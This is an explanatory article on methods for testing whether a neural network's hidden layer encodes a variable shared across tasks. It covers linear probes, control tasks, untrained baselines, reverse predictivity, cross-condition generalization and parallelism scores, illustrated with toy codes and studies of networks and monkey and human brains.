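# Testing whether a neural network's hidden layer encodes an abstract variable: probes, principal components, t-SNE and misleading class separation

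## What it means for a hidden layer to encode a variable shared across tasks

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and outputs one number, often after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative values with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs correct, and what the hidden layers encode is a by-product of this process that nobody specifies in advance.

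Suppose a network learns two tasks, judging whether a number is large and judging whether a reward is large. Its hidden layer might encode largeness once, in a form that serves both tasks, or in two unrelated codes, and its answers can be equally correct either way. Neuroscientists ask the same question about brains, with recorded neurons in place of units, because they care how the code affects behavior in new situations. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, argue that a code that keeps its form when circumstances change lets an animal or a network cope with combinations it has never met.

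### Activation vectors and conditions

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers its units output for one input. If the layer has three units, the vector is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. If it has a hundred units, the vector is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, where distances and angles work just as they do in three dimensions.

A task variable is a property of the input or situation that a task's correct answer depends on. A condition is one combination of values of all the variables in an experiment. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, on pictures of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. For each picture, the network had to output whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The conditions are the eight digits. Handwriting varies, so the pictures of one digit produce a cloud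 of nearby points rather than a single point. The average of the cloud is the condition mean.

A dichotomy is a division of the conditions into two groups, and it is balanced if the groups are the same size. With eight digits as the conditions, there are 35 balanced dichotomies, because there are 70 ways to choose four digits and each dichotomy is counted twice, once for each half. Two of the 35 are odd against even and small against large. Most of the others, such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 against 3, 4, 6 and 7, don't match any concept we have a word for. Researchers can use these to check what a method finds when there is no meaningful variable to find.

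### Probes and projections

To find out whether activation vectors carry a variable, researchers usually train a linear probe on them. This is a separate, very simple classifier or regression that takes activation vectors as its input, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a variable with two values, the probe computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the units' activations and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If the total is positive the probe predicts one value, and if it is negative the other. Geometrically, the probe puts a flat boundary through the activation space and checks on which side a point falls. Researchers then score it on samples that played no part in its training. If it predicts the variable well on new samples from the same conditions, the variable is decodable.

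The probe's total is also a projection. Projecting a cloud of points means mapping it onto fewer dimensions, as a shadow does. The probe projects the points onto a single line in the direction given by its weights. Projecting them onto a flat surface instead gives a picture that fits on a page. Any variation at right angles to that surface is lost, so two clouds that are far apart in the full space can overlap in the picture.

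Two methods produce most of the pictures of hidden layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the directions along which the data vary most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, traces this use of PCA back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow a small network's hidden states through a sentence word by word. The other method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), places the points afresh in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near, rather than projecting them.

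### Three codes for large and small

A toy example with three units is enough to show what can go wrong. A variable v takes the value +1 ("large") or −1 ("small"), and it matters in two tasks, A and B. That makes four conditions. Each has a mean in three-dimensional space, with a small amount of noise around it. The layer could arrange the four means in any of these ways:

| Code | Rule in task A | Rule in task B | A, large | A, small | B, large | B, small |
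|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (v, 3, 0) | (v, −3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) | (−1, −3, 0) |
| Separate | (v, 3, 0) | (0, −3, v) | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 0) | (0, −3, 1) | (0, −3, −1) |
| Reversed | (v, 3, 0) | (−v, −3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, −3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |

In all three codes, the second coordinate gives the task, +3 for A and −3 for B. Each code has four well-separated clouds, so separation alone cannot distinguish the codes. Within a task, the large and small clouds are 2 apart, and clouds from different tasks are at least 6 apart.

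Only the shared code contains a variable that the two tasks have in common, because its first coordinate gives v in both. In the separate code, the first coordinate gives v in task A but nothing in task B, where the third coordinate carries the size information. In the reversed code, the first coordinate carries size in both tasks, but a positive number means "large" in A and "small" in B.

The reversed code is the most misleading of them because its clouds occupy the same four positions as those of the shared code. Only the labels in task B are swapped, so the two codes would look identical in a plot without colours. The reversed code may also be a shared code for a different variable. Suppose "large" calls for the left button in task A and the right button in task B. The first coordinate then gives the button in both tasks, so a researcher who labelled the points by button would find a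 shared variable.

The difference can be described by the variable's coding direction in each task, which is the arrow from the "small" mean to the "large" mean. In task A this arrow is (2, 0, 0). In task B it is the same arrow for the shared code, the perpendicular arrow (0, 0, 2) for the separate code, and the opposite arrow (−2, 0, 0) for the reversed code. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analyse the same arrangement with an object's shape in place of size and its colour in place of the task. They show that a shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the two arrows align. The probe performs at chance when the arrows are perpendicular and is wrong more often than right when they point in opposing directions.

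Real layers mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. When Yang and colleagues trained an image network and tracked the angle between its two shape directions, the alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well short of perfect. Something like the reversed code may occur in practice too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the experimenters moved probes between 25 tasks in each of two language models, and some of the transfers scored below chance, which is the result that a reversed code would give. (So would bad luck, if the score is only a little below.)

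Each property in the example has its own coordinate, whereas most real units respond to a mixture of properties. This difference does not matter, because rotating the whole arrangement would produce such mixtures without changing any distance or angle. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can do just as well after the rotation as before it.

### Readable, shared, used

"The layer represents v" can mean at least three things: that v can be decoded from the activation vectors, that v has the same code in every task, or that the network uses v to produce its answers. People regularly treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

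Being readable is the weakest of the three. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares what different fields mean by "representation", puts it at the bottom of its scale, where any internal state that carries information about something represents it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives an example of how little readability can show. A powerful enough decoder could probably classify images from recordings of the retina, since everything an animal sees passes through it, but nobody would conclude that the retina's main purpose is classifying images. Neuroscientists move from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it" often enough that *Decoding the Brain* gives the inference a name, the decoder's dictum. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, found a similar problem in research on language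 models, where authors took a successful probe as a sign of the quality, readability or usability of the information, often without defining those words, and sometimes as a sign of how the model does its task.

All three codes in the example make v readable within each task. In the separate code, a single linear probe can even read v in both tasks by adding the first and third coordinates. So a variable can be readable in every task without being shared. A shared variable, however, is always readable in every task, because one fixed probe works in all of them.

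A linear probe can decode a variable that is not in an abstract format, meaning a format in which a probe trained on some conditions also works on others. Bernardi and colleagues taught monkeys a task with two hidden contexts, each with its own rules about which response each picture called for and which reward it brought. Just after a picture appeared, a linear probe could decode the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the probe on some conditions and tested it on others, it did no better than chance. Context was therefore not in an abstract format in this area at that moment, although it had been shortly before the picture appeared. The contrast was even starker in their digit network. Probes could decode all 35 dichotomies from its second hidden layer almost perfectly, but only parity and size, the two the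 network had learned to output, were in an abstract format.

The format can also differ between brain regions. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, had monkeys sort the same stimuli by colour in two tasks that required different eye movements. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a colour classifier trained in one task also worked in the other. In the striatum, colour was decodable, but the classifier did not transfer between tasks. The same animals therefore seem to have a shared code in one region and separate codes in the other. The striatal result is less certain because it rests on 149 neurons, compared with 480 in the prefrontal region, and weak transfer is easier to miss with fewer neurons.

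Correct behaviour is a poor guide to whether a variable is encoded in an abstract format, because the format can differ between individuals who are equally good at the task. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, studied two monkeys that followed a visual cue telling them to repeat their last choice or switch. While the cue was on the screen, the rule could be decoded in both animals, but it was in an abstract format in only one. In the other, it reached that format after the cue had gone.

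The toy variable, "large" against "small", has a human counterpart. Luyckx, Nili and colleagues (2019), in *Neural structure mapping in human probabilistic reward learning*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 46 people who saw the digits 1 to 6 in one task and, in another, learned how often each of six pictures of coloured donkeys paid out. The pattern for 6 resembled the pattern for the best-paying donkey, the pattern for 1 resembled that for the worst, and the patterns in between matched in order. The researchers also found a single brain wave that grew with both number and payout, which could have explained the match, but the match survived when they removed that wave statistically. Scalp recordings combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they can show a common pattern but not that the same cells produce it.

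A shared code for a variable does not show that later layers use it. In the toy example, the next layer could give the first coordinate a weight of zero, and then v would have a perfect shared code but no effect on any answer. A network can also use v to get both tasks right without having a shared code for it. With the separate code, a unit in the next layer can add the first and third coordinates to get v in both tasks. With the reversed code, the network can flip the sign of the first coordinate whenever the second indicates task B, which takes a nonlinear step that an ordinary network can easily perform.

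Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how accurately probes could read a variable from a layer did not match whether the network used it there. They studied an image model that was trained to count black shapes on a grid and keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. To test for use, they copied a patch's vector from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those vectors had no effect. Probes were much less accurate on the same patches in the middle layers, where copying one vector could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. With more objects, copying moved the answer in the right direction but did not reliably produce the correct total, so the middle layers probably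 carry a rough trace of the count that the model uses. The study covered a single trained model on a very artificial task.

Language models show a similar mismatch. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods often recovered a concept's place in a hierarchy from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found only weakly influenced the words the model predicted. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both measures.

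Some philosophers would reserve the word "representation" for cases where the model has been shown to use the encoded information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the activations correlate with the property, that the model uses this information for its task, and that the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) credits these criteria to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and disputes whether the last one should be included. None of the criteria requires the code to be the same across tasks. A layer that encodes the property differently in each task could meet all three in both, so even a strict definition of representation leaves open whether the tasks share a variable.

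## Linear probes and what a high score shows

Most searches for a variable in a hidden layer begin with a linear probe, because it is quick to train and gives a single score. That score is hard to interpret, because a probe can do well on a variable the network never learned and fail on one the layer clearly encodes.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers run inputs through the frozen network and save one layer's activation vector h for each input, along with the value of the variable. They fit the probe to part of this data and score it on the rest. Belinkov points out that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as the network and its training data, so it never measures the network alone.

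If the variable has two values, the probe is usually a logistic regression. It takes the probe's total, written s = w·h + b for short, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels a high probability. If the variable is a quantity, such as an object's position, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where y is the true value, the sum runs over the training samples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty α discourages large weights, which a probe needs if it is to exploit tiny chance differences between samples. Researchers often pick α by cross-validation: they hold out one slice of the training data at a time and keep the α that predicts the held-out slices best.

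The score for a classifier is usually its accuracy. For a regression it is usually R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of y. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average of y has an R² of 0.

Researchers keep probes linear mainly because a simple probe can't compute much itself. Lee and Kondor (2026) add a mathematical reason in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two networks can give identical outputs while their final hidden layers differ by a rotation, a stretch and a shift. A linear probe for one network then has an exact counterpart for the other, so its success doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They prove that the only probe families of limited size with this property are polynomials up to some fixed degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case. The proof covers the final hidden layer, and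 earlier layers may not have the same symmetry.

### Why separation is cheap in many dimensions

A linear boundary can split a small number of points in any way if there are enough dimensions. For the probe to give each point h its label, +1 or −1, its weights w and bias b must satisfy the equation w·h + b = label. A layer with d units gives the probe d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the bias. With d + 1 points, there are as many equations as unknowns, and a solution exists for every possible labelling, including a random one, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

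Seven units are therefore enough for a linear boundary to split eight condition means in any way. A layer of 100 units can produce all 35 balanced dichotomies of eight digits, unless the means happen to lie in fewer than seven dimensions, so it was unsurprising that probes could decode all 35 in Bernardi and colleagues' digit network.

With more than d + 1 points, some splits become impossible, and Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many remain. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, state his result for boundaries that pass through the origin. In m dimensions, the number of labellings of N points that such a boundary can produce is

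C(N, m) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose m−1)],

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a.

The constant b adds one dimension, so m is d + 1. When N is no larger than m, the formula gives 2ᴺ, so every labelling is separable. When N is twice m, exactly half are. For a layer of 100 units, a coin-flip labelling of 202 points therefore has an even chance of being separable, and one of 150 points is almost certain to be.

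The formula comes from adding points one at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. A new point usually falls on one side of the boundary, so an existing labelling extends in only one way. But if the boundary can be moved to pass through the new point without changing the other labels, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so there are C(N, m−1) such labellings. This gives C(N+1, m) = C(N, m) + C(N, m−1).

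A perfect score on the training samples shows very little, so researchers score probes on held-out samples. A probe will fail this test if coin flips decided the label of each picture, but it will pass if they decided the label of each digit. A new picture of a 3 lands among the other 3s, and the probe labels it correctly because it has in effect memorised one label per cluster. Detecting this requires holding out whole conditions, in this case every picture of some digits, as cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) does.

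Separation is harder in practice when noise blurs the clouds together, even if a boundary separates their means, or when the means are not in general position. In the shared toy code, all four means lie in one plane, and no linear boundary can separate "A, large" and "B, small" from the other two. In the separate code, the means don't lie in one plane, so a probe can make this arbitrary split too. An orderly code can therefore allow fewer splits than a disorderly one.

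### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

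A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

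Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

This points to a weakness that Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) later tested in *Probing via Prompting*. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same whichever network supplied the activations. They repeated the experiment on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, using two ordinary probes and a prompting method. The prompting method puts trained vectors in front of the input and has GPT-2 produce the tag itself.

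| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained copy | Random tags, untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for all three methods when the network was untrained, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Which method looks best also depends on the control. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the untrained network, it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least on its own.

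Control tasks remain standard, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network. But how the labels are shuffled matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that score nearly 100% on a task about odd and even counts, while control probes stay at 50%. Its control shuffles labels between whole sequences, so no probe, however powerful, could predict the label of a held-out sequence. Such a control checks for errors in the procedure, but it is a poor measure of how much the probe can memorise.

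For a variable shared across tasks, the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control is an arbitrary dichotomy of the conditions. Against this control, parity and size in the digit network would have a selectivity near zero, because probes decoded the arbitrary dichotomies almost as well. Yet the network had learned both variables. Low selectivity makes a high probe score uninformative, but it doesn't show that the variable is missing.

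### Untrained networks as a baseline

A random-initialization baseline is the same analysis run on the same architecture before any training. Its scores are often surprisingly high. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the logistic probe tagged 38.8% of words correctly from the untrained copy of GPT-2, about three times the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. Random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information, and a probe can recover some of it.

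*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard statistics of the time picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In a similar result from the paper, a simple probe of the language model BERT could predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, even after all of BERT's weights were replaced with random ones. The paper recommends formally testing whether a trained network's score stands out from those of randomized versions. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. Randomizing only some layers, or using a partly trained network, can help locate where a difference arises.

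If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, that shows that training made the variable easier to read, but not that the task required it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those networks.

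### Predicting the layer from the variable

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) distinguish two kinds of layer that can give the same high probe score. In what they call a linear world model, most of the variation in the activation vectors follows the variables of interest. The other kind computes a great many functions of the input, and the variables are just some of the things a probe could read from it.

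Their argument that the second kind is easy to get starts from a layer in which each unit computes a randomly chosen function of the input. A probe adds these functions together with weights of its own. Many smooth variables are equal to a weighted average over all the functions that the units could have computed. A layer with d units contains a random sample of d of these functions, so its weighted sum approximates the full average in the way that a poll approximates a population. The expected squared error is at most

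kK²R²/d,

where k is the number of variables, K limits the size of the random functions and R measures how complicated the variables are as functions of the input. Doubling the number of units halves this limit, and training plays no part in it. The argument shows that good weights exist, not that a probe will find them from a limited number of samples.

To see how wide a layer has to be in practice, the researchers picked random points in a square, scrambled their coordinates with 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small two-layer network. At a width of about 100 units, a probe could recover both coordinates from an untrained network with an R² near 1. Except at very small widths, this ordinary probe score, called the forward R², did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

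They propose three other measures that can. Reverse predictivity swaps the roles and predicts the activation vector f from the variables z, using the best linear fit Wz + μ:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − f̄‖²,

where f̄ is the average activation vector and E means the average over inputs. The result is the share of the layer's variance that the variables explain. If a layer contains k variables with variance 1 and M unrelated directions with variance s², the forward R² is 1 but the reverse R² is k/(k + s²M), which approaches zero as M grows.

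The reverse score has a ceiling, because r independent variables can't explain more variance than the r directions along which the layer varies most. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the layer's principal components, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

Cᵣ = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling makes it easier to compare networks.

Spectral concentration measures whether the variables account for the layer's leading directions. For each of the top r principal components, it takes the share of variance that a linear function of the variables explains, and then averages these shares:

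SC = (R²₁ + … + R²ᵣ) / r.

The remaining measure is transfer between conditions. For instance, one can fit the probe weights w in one condition, keep them fixed, and compute the correlation between w·h and z in a new condition. This measure is the most relevant for testing whether the conditions share a variable, and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a version of it.

The simulation gave these results at a width of 1,024 units. Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. The transfer test used points further from the centre of the square than any in the probe's training data.

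| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse predictivity separates the networks most clearly. The other two measures work better at smaller widths, where untrained networks score lower on them.

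The reverse score measures how much of the layer's variance a set of variables explains, not whether their code stays the same across tasks, so a shared variable can have a low score. In the shared toy code, size has a variance of 1 and task has a variance of 9, so size explains only 10% of the layer's variance even though both tasks encode it identically. When size and task are both included, the shared code scores 100%, the separate code 95% and the reversed code 90%.

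### What the measures found in trained image networks

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, on computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene came in two visual styles with the same layout, and the variables were the figures' 12 position coordinates.

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
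| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The correlations come from an average over image patches, and the other rows come from a single summary vector. Training clearly made a difference on every measure, but DINOv3 is far from a linear world model of these positions. Its reverse score was only about a third of the maximum, even relative to the ceiling. The correlation across styles suggests that the code for position is partly shared between the two styles and partly specific to each.

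In the forward comparison, the gap between the trained and untrained networks is partly due to the ridge penalty. Activations in the untrained network vary much less, so the same penalty restricts its probe more. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while the trained score rose only to 0.91. Anyone using an untrained baseline should therefore tune the probe separately for each network.

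Another control, in the study's appendix, used a linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than any probe on DINOv3. The reverse score for the pixels was 0.17, about the same as for DINOv3. So the positions were already easy to predict linearly from the drawings, and the trained network had no advantage over its input on these two measures.

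The comparison with untrained networks also varied between datasets and architectures. On dSprites, a set of very simple shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.61 untrained and only 0.09 trained. The researchers attribute this to an untrained network staying close to its input, since in such simple images the variables account for much of the variation between pixels. Transfer wasn't a reliable sign of training either. For CLIP, an image network trained on captions, the correlation across styles was 0.31 before training and 0.34 after. For ResNet-50, an older design, it was higher in the untrained network, at 0.46 compared with 0.27 in the trained one.

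The researchers treat their measures as ways to rule out a linear world model, since a low score is evidence against one but a high score doesn't establish it. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also undervalue variables that occupy directions with little variance. The scores depend on which variables the researcher lists and how they are encoded as numbers. In two of six comparisons on the simple benchmarks, a different encoding changed whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher. The study covers only image networks, although the same measures would work on language models.

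### Variables that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail completely on a variable that the layer contains. Suppose two units place every "yes" input on a circle of radius 1, spread evenly around it, and every "no" input at the centre. Distance from the centre separates the two groups perfectly, but they have the same mean and the data look the same in every direction, so logistic regression produces weights of zero and gives every point the same probability. A line just to one side of the centre would get 75% right if the groups were the same size, but logistic regression doesn't find it. Adding the squares of the two activations as inputs solves the problem, because h₁² + h₂² is 1 on the circle and 0 at the centre.

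The reversed toy code is a similar case. Its four means lie on a circle around the origin, and the labels alternate between "large" and "small" around the circle. A linear probe trained on both tasks together therefore can't decode size, even though a separate probe for each task decodes it perfectly. Multiplying the first two coordinates recovers size, since the product is positive for "large" and negative for "small" in both tasks.

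Lee and Kondor tested the same pattern in a simulated 64-dimensional layer, where the label depended on whether two hidden variables matched. A linear probe scored 50.1%, and a quadratic probe, which also uses squares and products of activations, scored 100%. The 64 dimensions didn't help the linear probe because the four condition means lay in a single plane. They also tried circles with more alternating points. With 2N points, a polynomial probe of degree N succeeded and one of degree N − 1 stayed at chance.

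A linear probe can still read most of a variable encoded as position around a ring. In an earlier test with drawn faces, Kutluozen and colleagues found that a probe's predictions of skin hue correlated with the true values at 0.93. The errors were concentrated at the two ends of the scale, because hue is circular and a linear probe's output can't jump from 1 back to 0. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle instead avoids this jump.

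Trained networks can use information that a linear probe mostly misses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the hidden layer that fed its output stage reached only about 20%. This gap was possible because the output stage was a small nonlinear network. With the usual linear output stage, a network has to make its answers linearly readable by the last layer. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

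A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. It shows only that the variable isn't linearly readable at that point in the network. The obvious next step is to try a more flexible probe, but that makes high scores easier to get. On a layer of 100 units, a full quadratic probe has 5,151 adjustable numbers instead of 101, so by Cover's result it can split almost any 5,151 points into two classes in every possible way.

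Lee and Kondor tested whether probes on Pythia language models could detect whether a subject and verb agreed in number. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Linear probes reached 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the model's size. Full quadratic probes reached 0.82 to 0.87, though they fitted their training data almost perfectly. A compromise between the two, with the quadratic part restricted to a single product of two weighted sums, did best, at 0.90 to 0.96.

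## Testing whether one code serves every task

A probe can't reveal a shared code if it is trained and tested on the same tasks, however flexible it is. The direct test is to train the probe on one task and use it on another. Neuroscientists had run versions of this test for years when Bernardi and colleagues named it cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and combined it with two other measures, the parallelism score and shattering dimensionality.

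### Holding out conditions

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures how well a linear classifier trained on some conditions works on others. Ordinary decoding splits the samples at random, so every condition appears in both the training and test data. To compute CCGP for a dichotomy such as large against small, researchers train the classifier on samples from some conditions on each side and test it on samples from the rest. They repeat this for every possible choice of training conditions and average the accuracies.

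Bernardi and colleagues had eight conditions, so each side of a balanced dichotomy had four. They trained a probe on three conditions from each side and tested it on the remaining one from each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 splits. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, also had eight conditions but trained on two from each side, which gives 36 splits. Scores from the two procedures aren't directly comparable, because a probe usually generalizes better when trained on more conditions.

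Averaging over every split can give the wrong answer about whether two tasks share a variable. In the separate toy code, the first coordinate encodes size in task A and the third encodes it in task B. If each task uses two pictures, encoded by a fourth unit, there are eight conditions, and any three "large" conditions include at least one from each task. A probe trained on three large and three small conditions can therefore learn to add the first and third coordinates. It will then classify the held-out conditions perfectly, giving a CCGP of 1 even though the tasks have separate codes.

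The average can also be too low. In the shared toy code, one split trains the probe on "A, large" against "B, small". These conditions differ by 6 along the task coordinate and only 2 along the size coordinate, so the probe mostly learns to tell the tasks apart and gets both held-out conditions wrong. Two of the four splits fail this way, so the average is 0.5 even though the code is perfectly shared.

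Holding out a whole task avoids both errors. The probe is trained on task A and tested on task B, then trained on B and tested on A. The CCGP is the average of the two accuracies. The toy scores below use this version.

### Comparing coding directions

The parallelism score doesn't need a classifier. With two tasks, it is the cosine of the angle between the coding directions u_A and u_B, the arrows from the "small" mean to the "large" mean in each task:

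α = (u_A · u_B) / (‖u_A‖ ‖u_B‖).

With more conditions, it isn't obvious which "large" condition to pair with which "small" one, so Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing. Four conditions on each side can be paired in 24 ways, and each pairing gives four coding directions. For each pairing, they average the cosines over the six pairs of directions, and they report the highest of the 24 averages. This maximum tends to be above zero even for randomly placed points, so the chance level has to be estimated by running the same search on randomized data.

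The number of pairings grows very fast with the number of conditions, so larger experiments pair conditions by label. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, scanned people's brains while they followed instructions that combined one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, giving 64 combinations. To compare two logic rules, the researchers subtracted the activity for one from the activity for the other within each of the 16 combinations of sensory and motor rules, then averaged the cosines between the 16 resulting directions. In the brain regions with significant scores, parallelism was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules.

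If each coding direction is the sum of a part common to all settings and a part unrelated to the other directions, the cosine between two directions is the common part's share of the squared length. Under this assumption, only 15% to 29% of the code was common. But brain scans are noisy, and measurement noise counts towards the unrelated part, so the true share is probably higher.

Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of ordinary decoding over all balanced dichotomies, which are the ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. There are 35 such splits for eight conditions and three for four conditions. This average measures how many different distinctions a linear probe could draw, including meaningless ones.

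### Scores for the three toy codes

In all three toy codes, a probe trained and tested within one task decodes size perfectly if there is little noise. The other scores differ:

| Code | Decoding, one probe trained on both tasks | CCGP | Parallelism score | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Separate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.83 |

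As before, a probe trained on one task performs at chance on the other if the two tasks encode size along perpendicular directions. If the directions are opposite, the probe is always wrong, and no single linear boundary can classify size correctly in both tasks.

The last column averages a linear probe's accuracy over three balanced dichotomies: size, task, and "A, large" with "B, small" against the other two conditions. The probe is at chance (0.5) on the third dichotomy in the shared code and on size in the reversed code, so both codes score (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83. The separate code scores 1 because the probe succeeds on all three, so a high value is not evidence of a shared variable.

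The last dichotomy is the button press from the original example. Its CCGP and parallelism score are both 1 in the reversed code. When a variable scores far below chance, it is worth checking whether some combination of that variable and the task has an abstract format.

### From the angle to the error rate

Yang and colleagues derived a formula that links the cosine α to the error a probe makes in the other task. A probe trained in task A projects every activation vector onto the direction of u_A. In task B the two means are ‖u_B‖ apart, but along the probe's direction the gap is only ‖u_B‖α. With the decision threshold halfway between them, each mean is ‖u_B‖α/2 from the threshold. If the noise along this direction is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, then

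error ≈ Φ(−(‖u_B‖ / 2σ) · α),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose the two means are four standard deviations apart. The error is then about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0 and 98% at α = −1. A cosine of 0.5 means the coding directions are 60 degrees apart, so a transfer accuracy of 84% can come from codes that are only partly shared. When Yang and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on artificial data, its measured transfer error stayed close to the formula's prediction throughout training.

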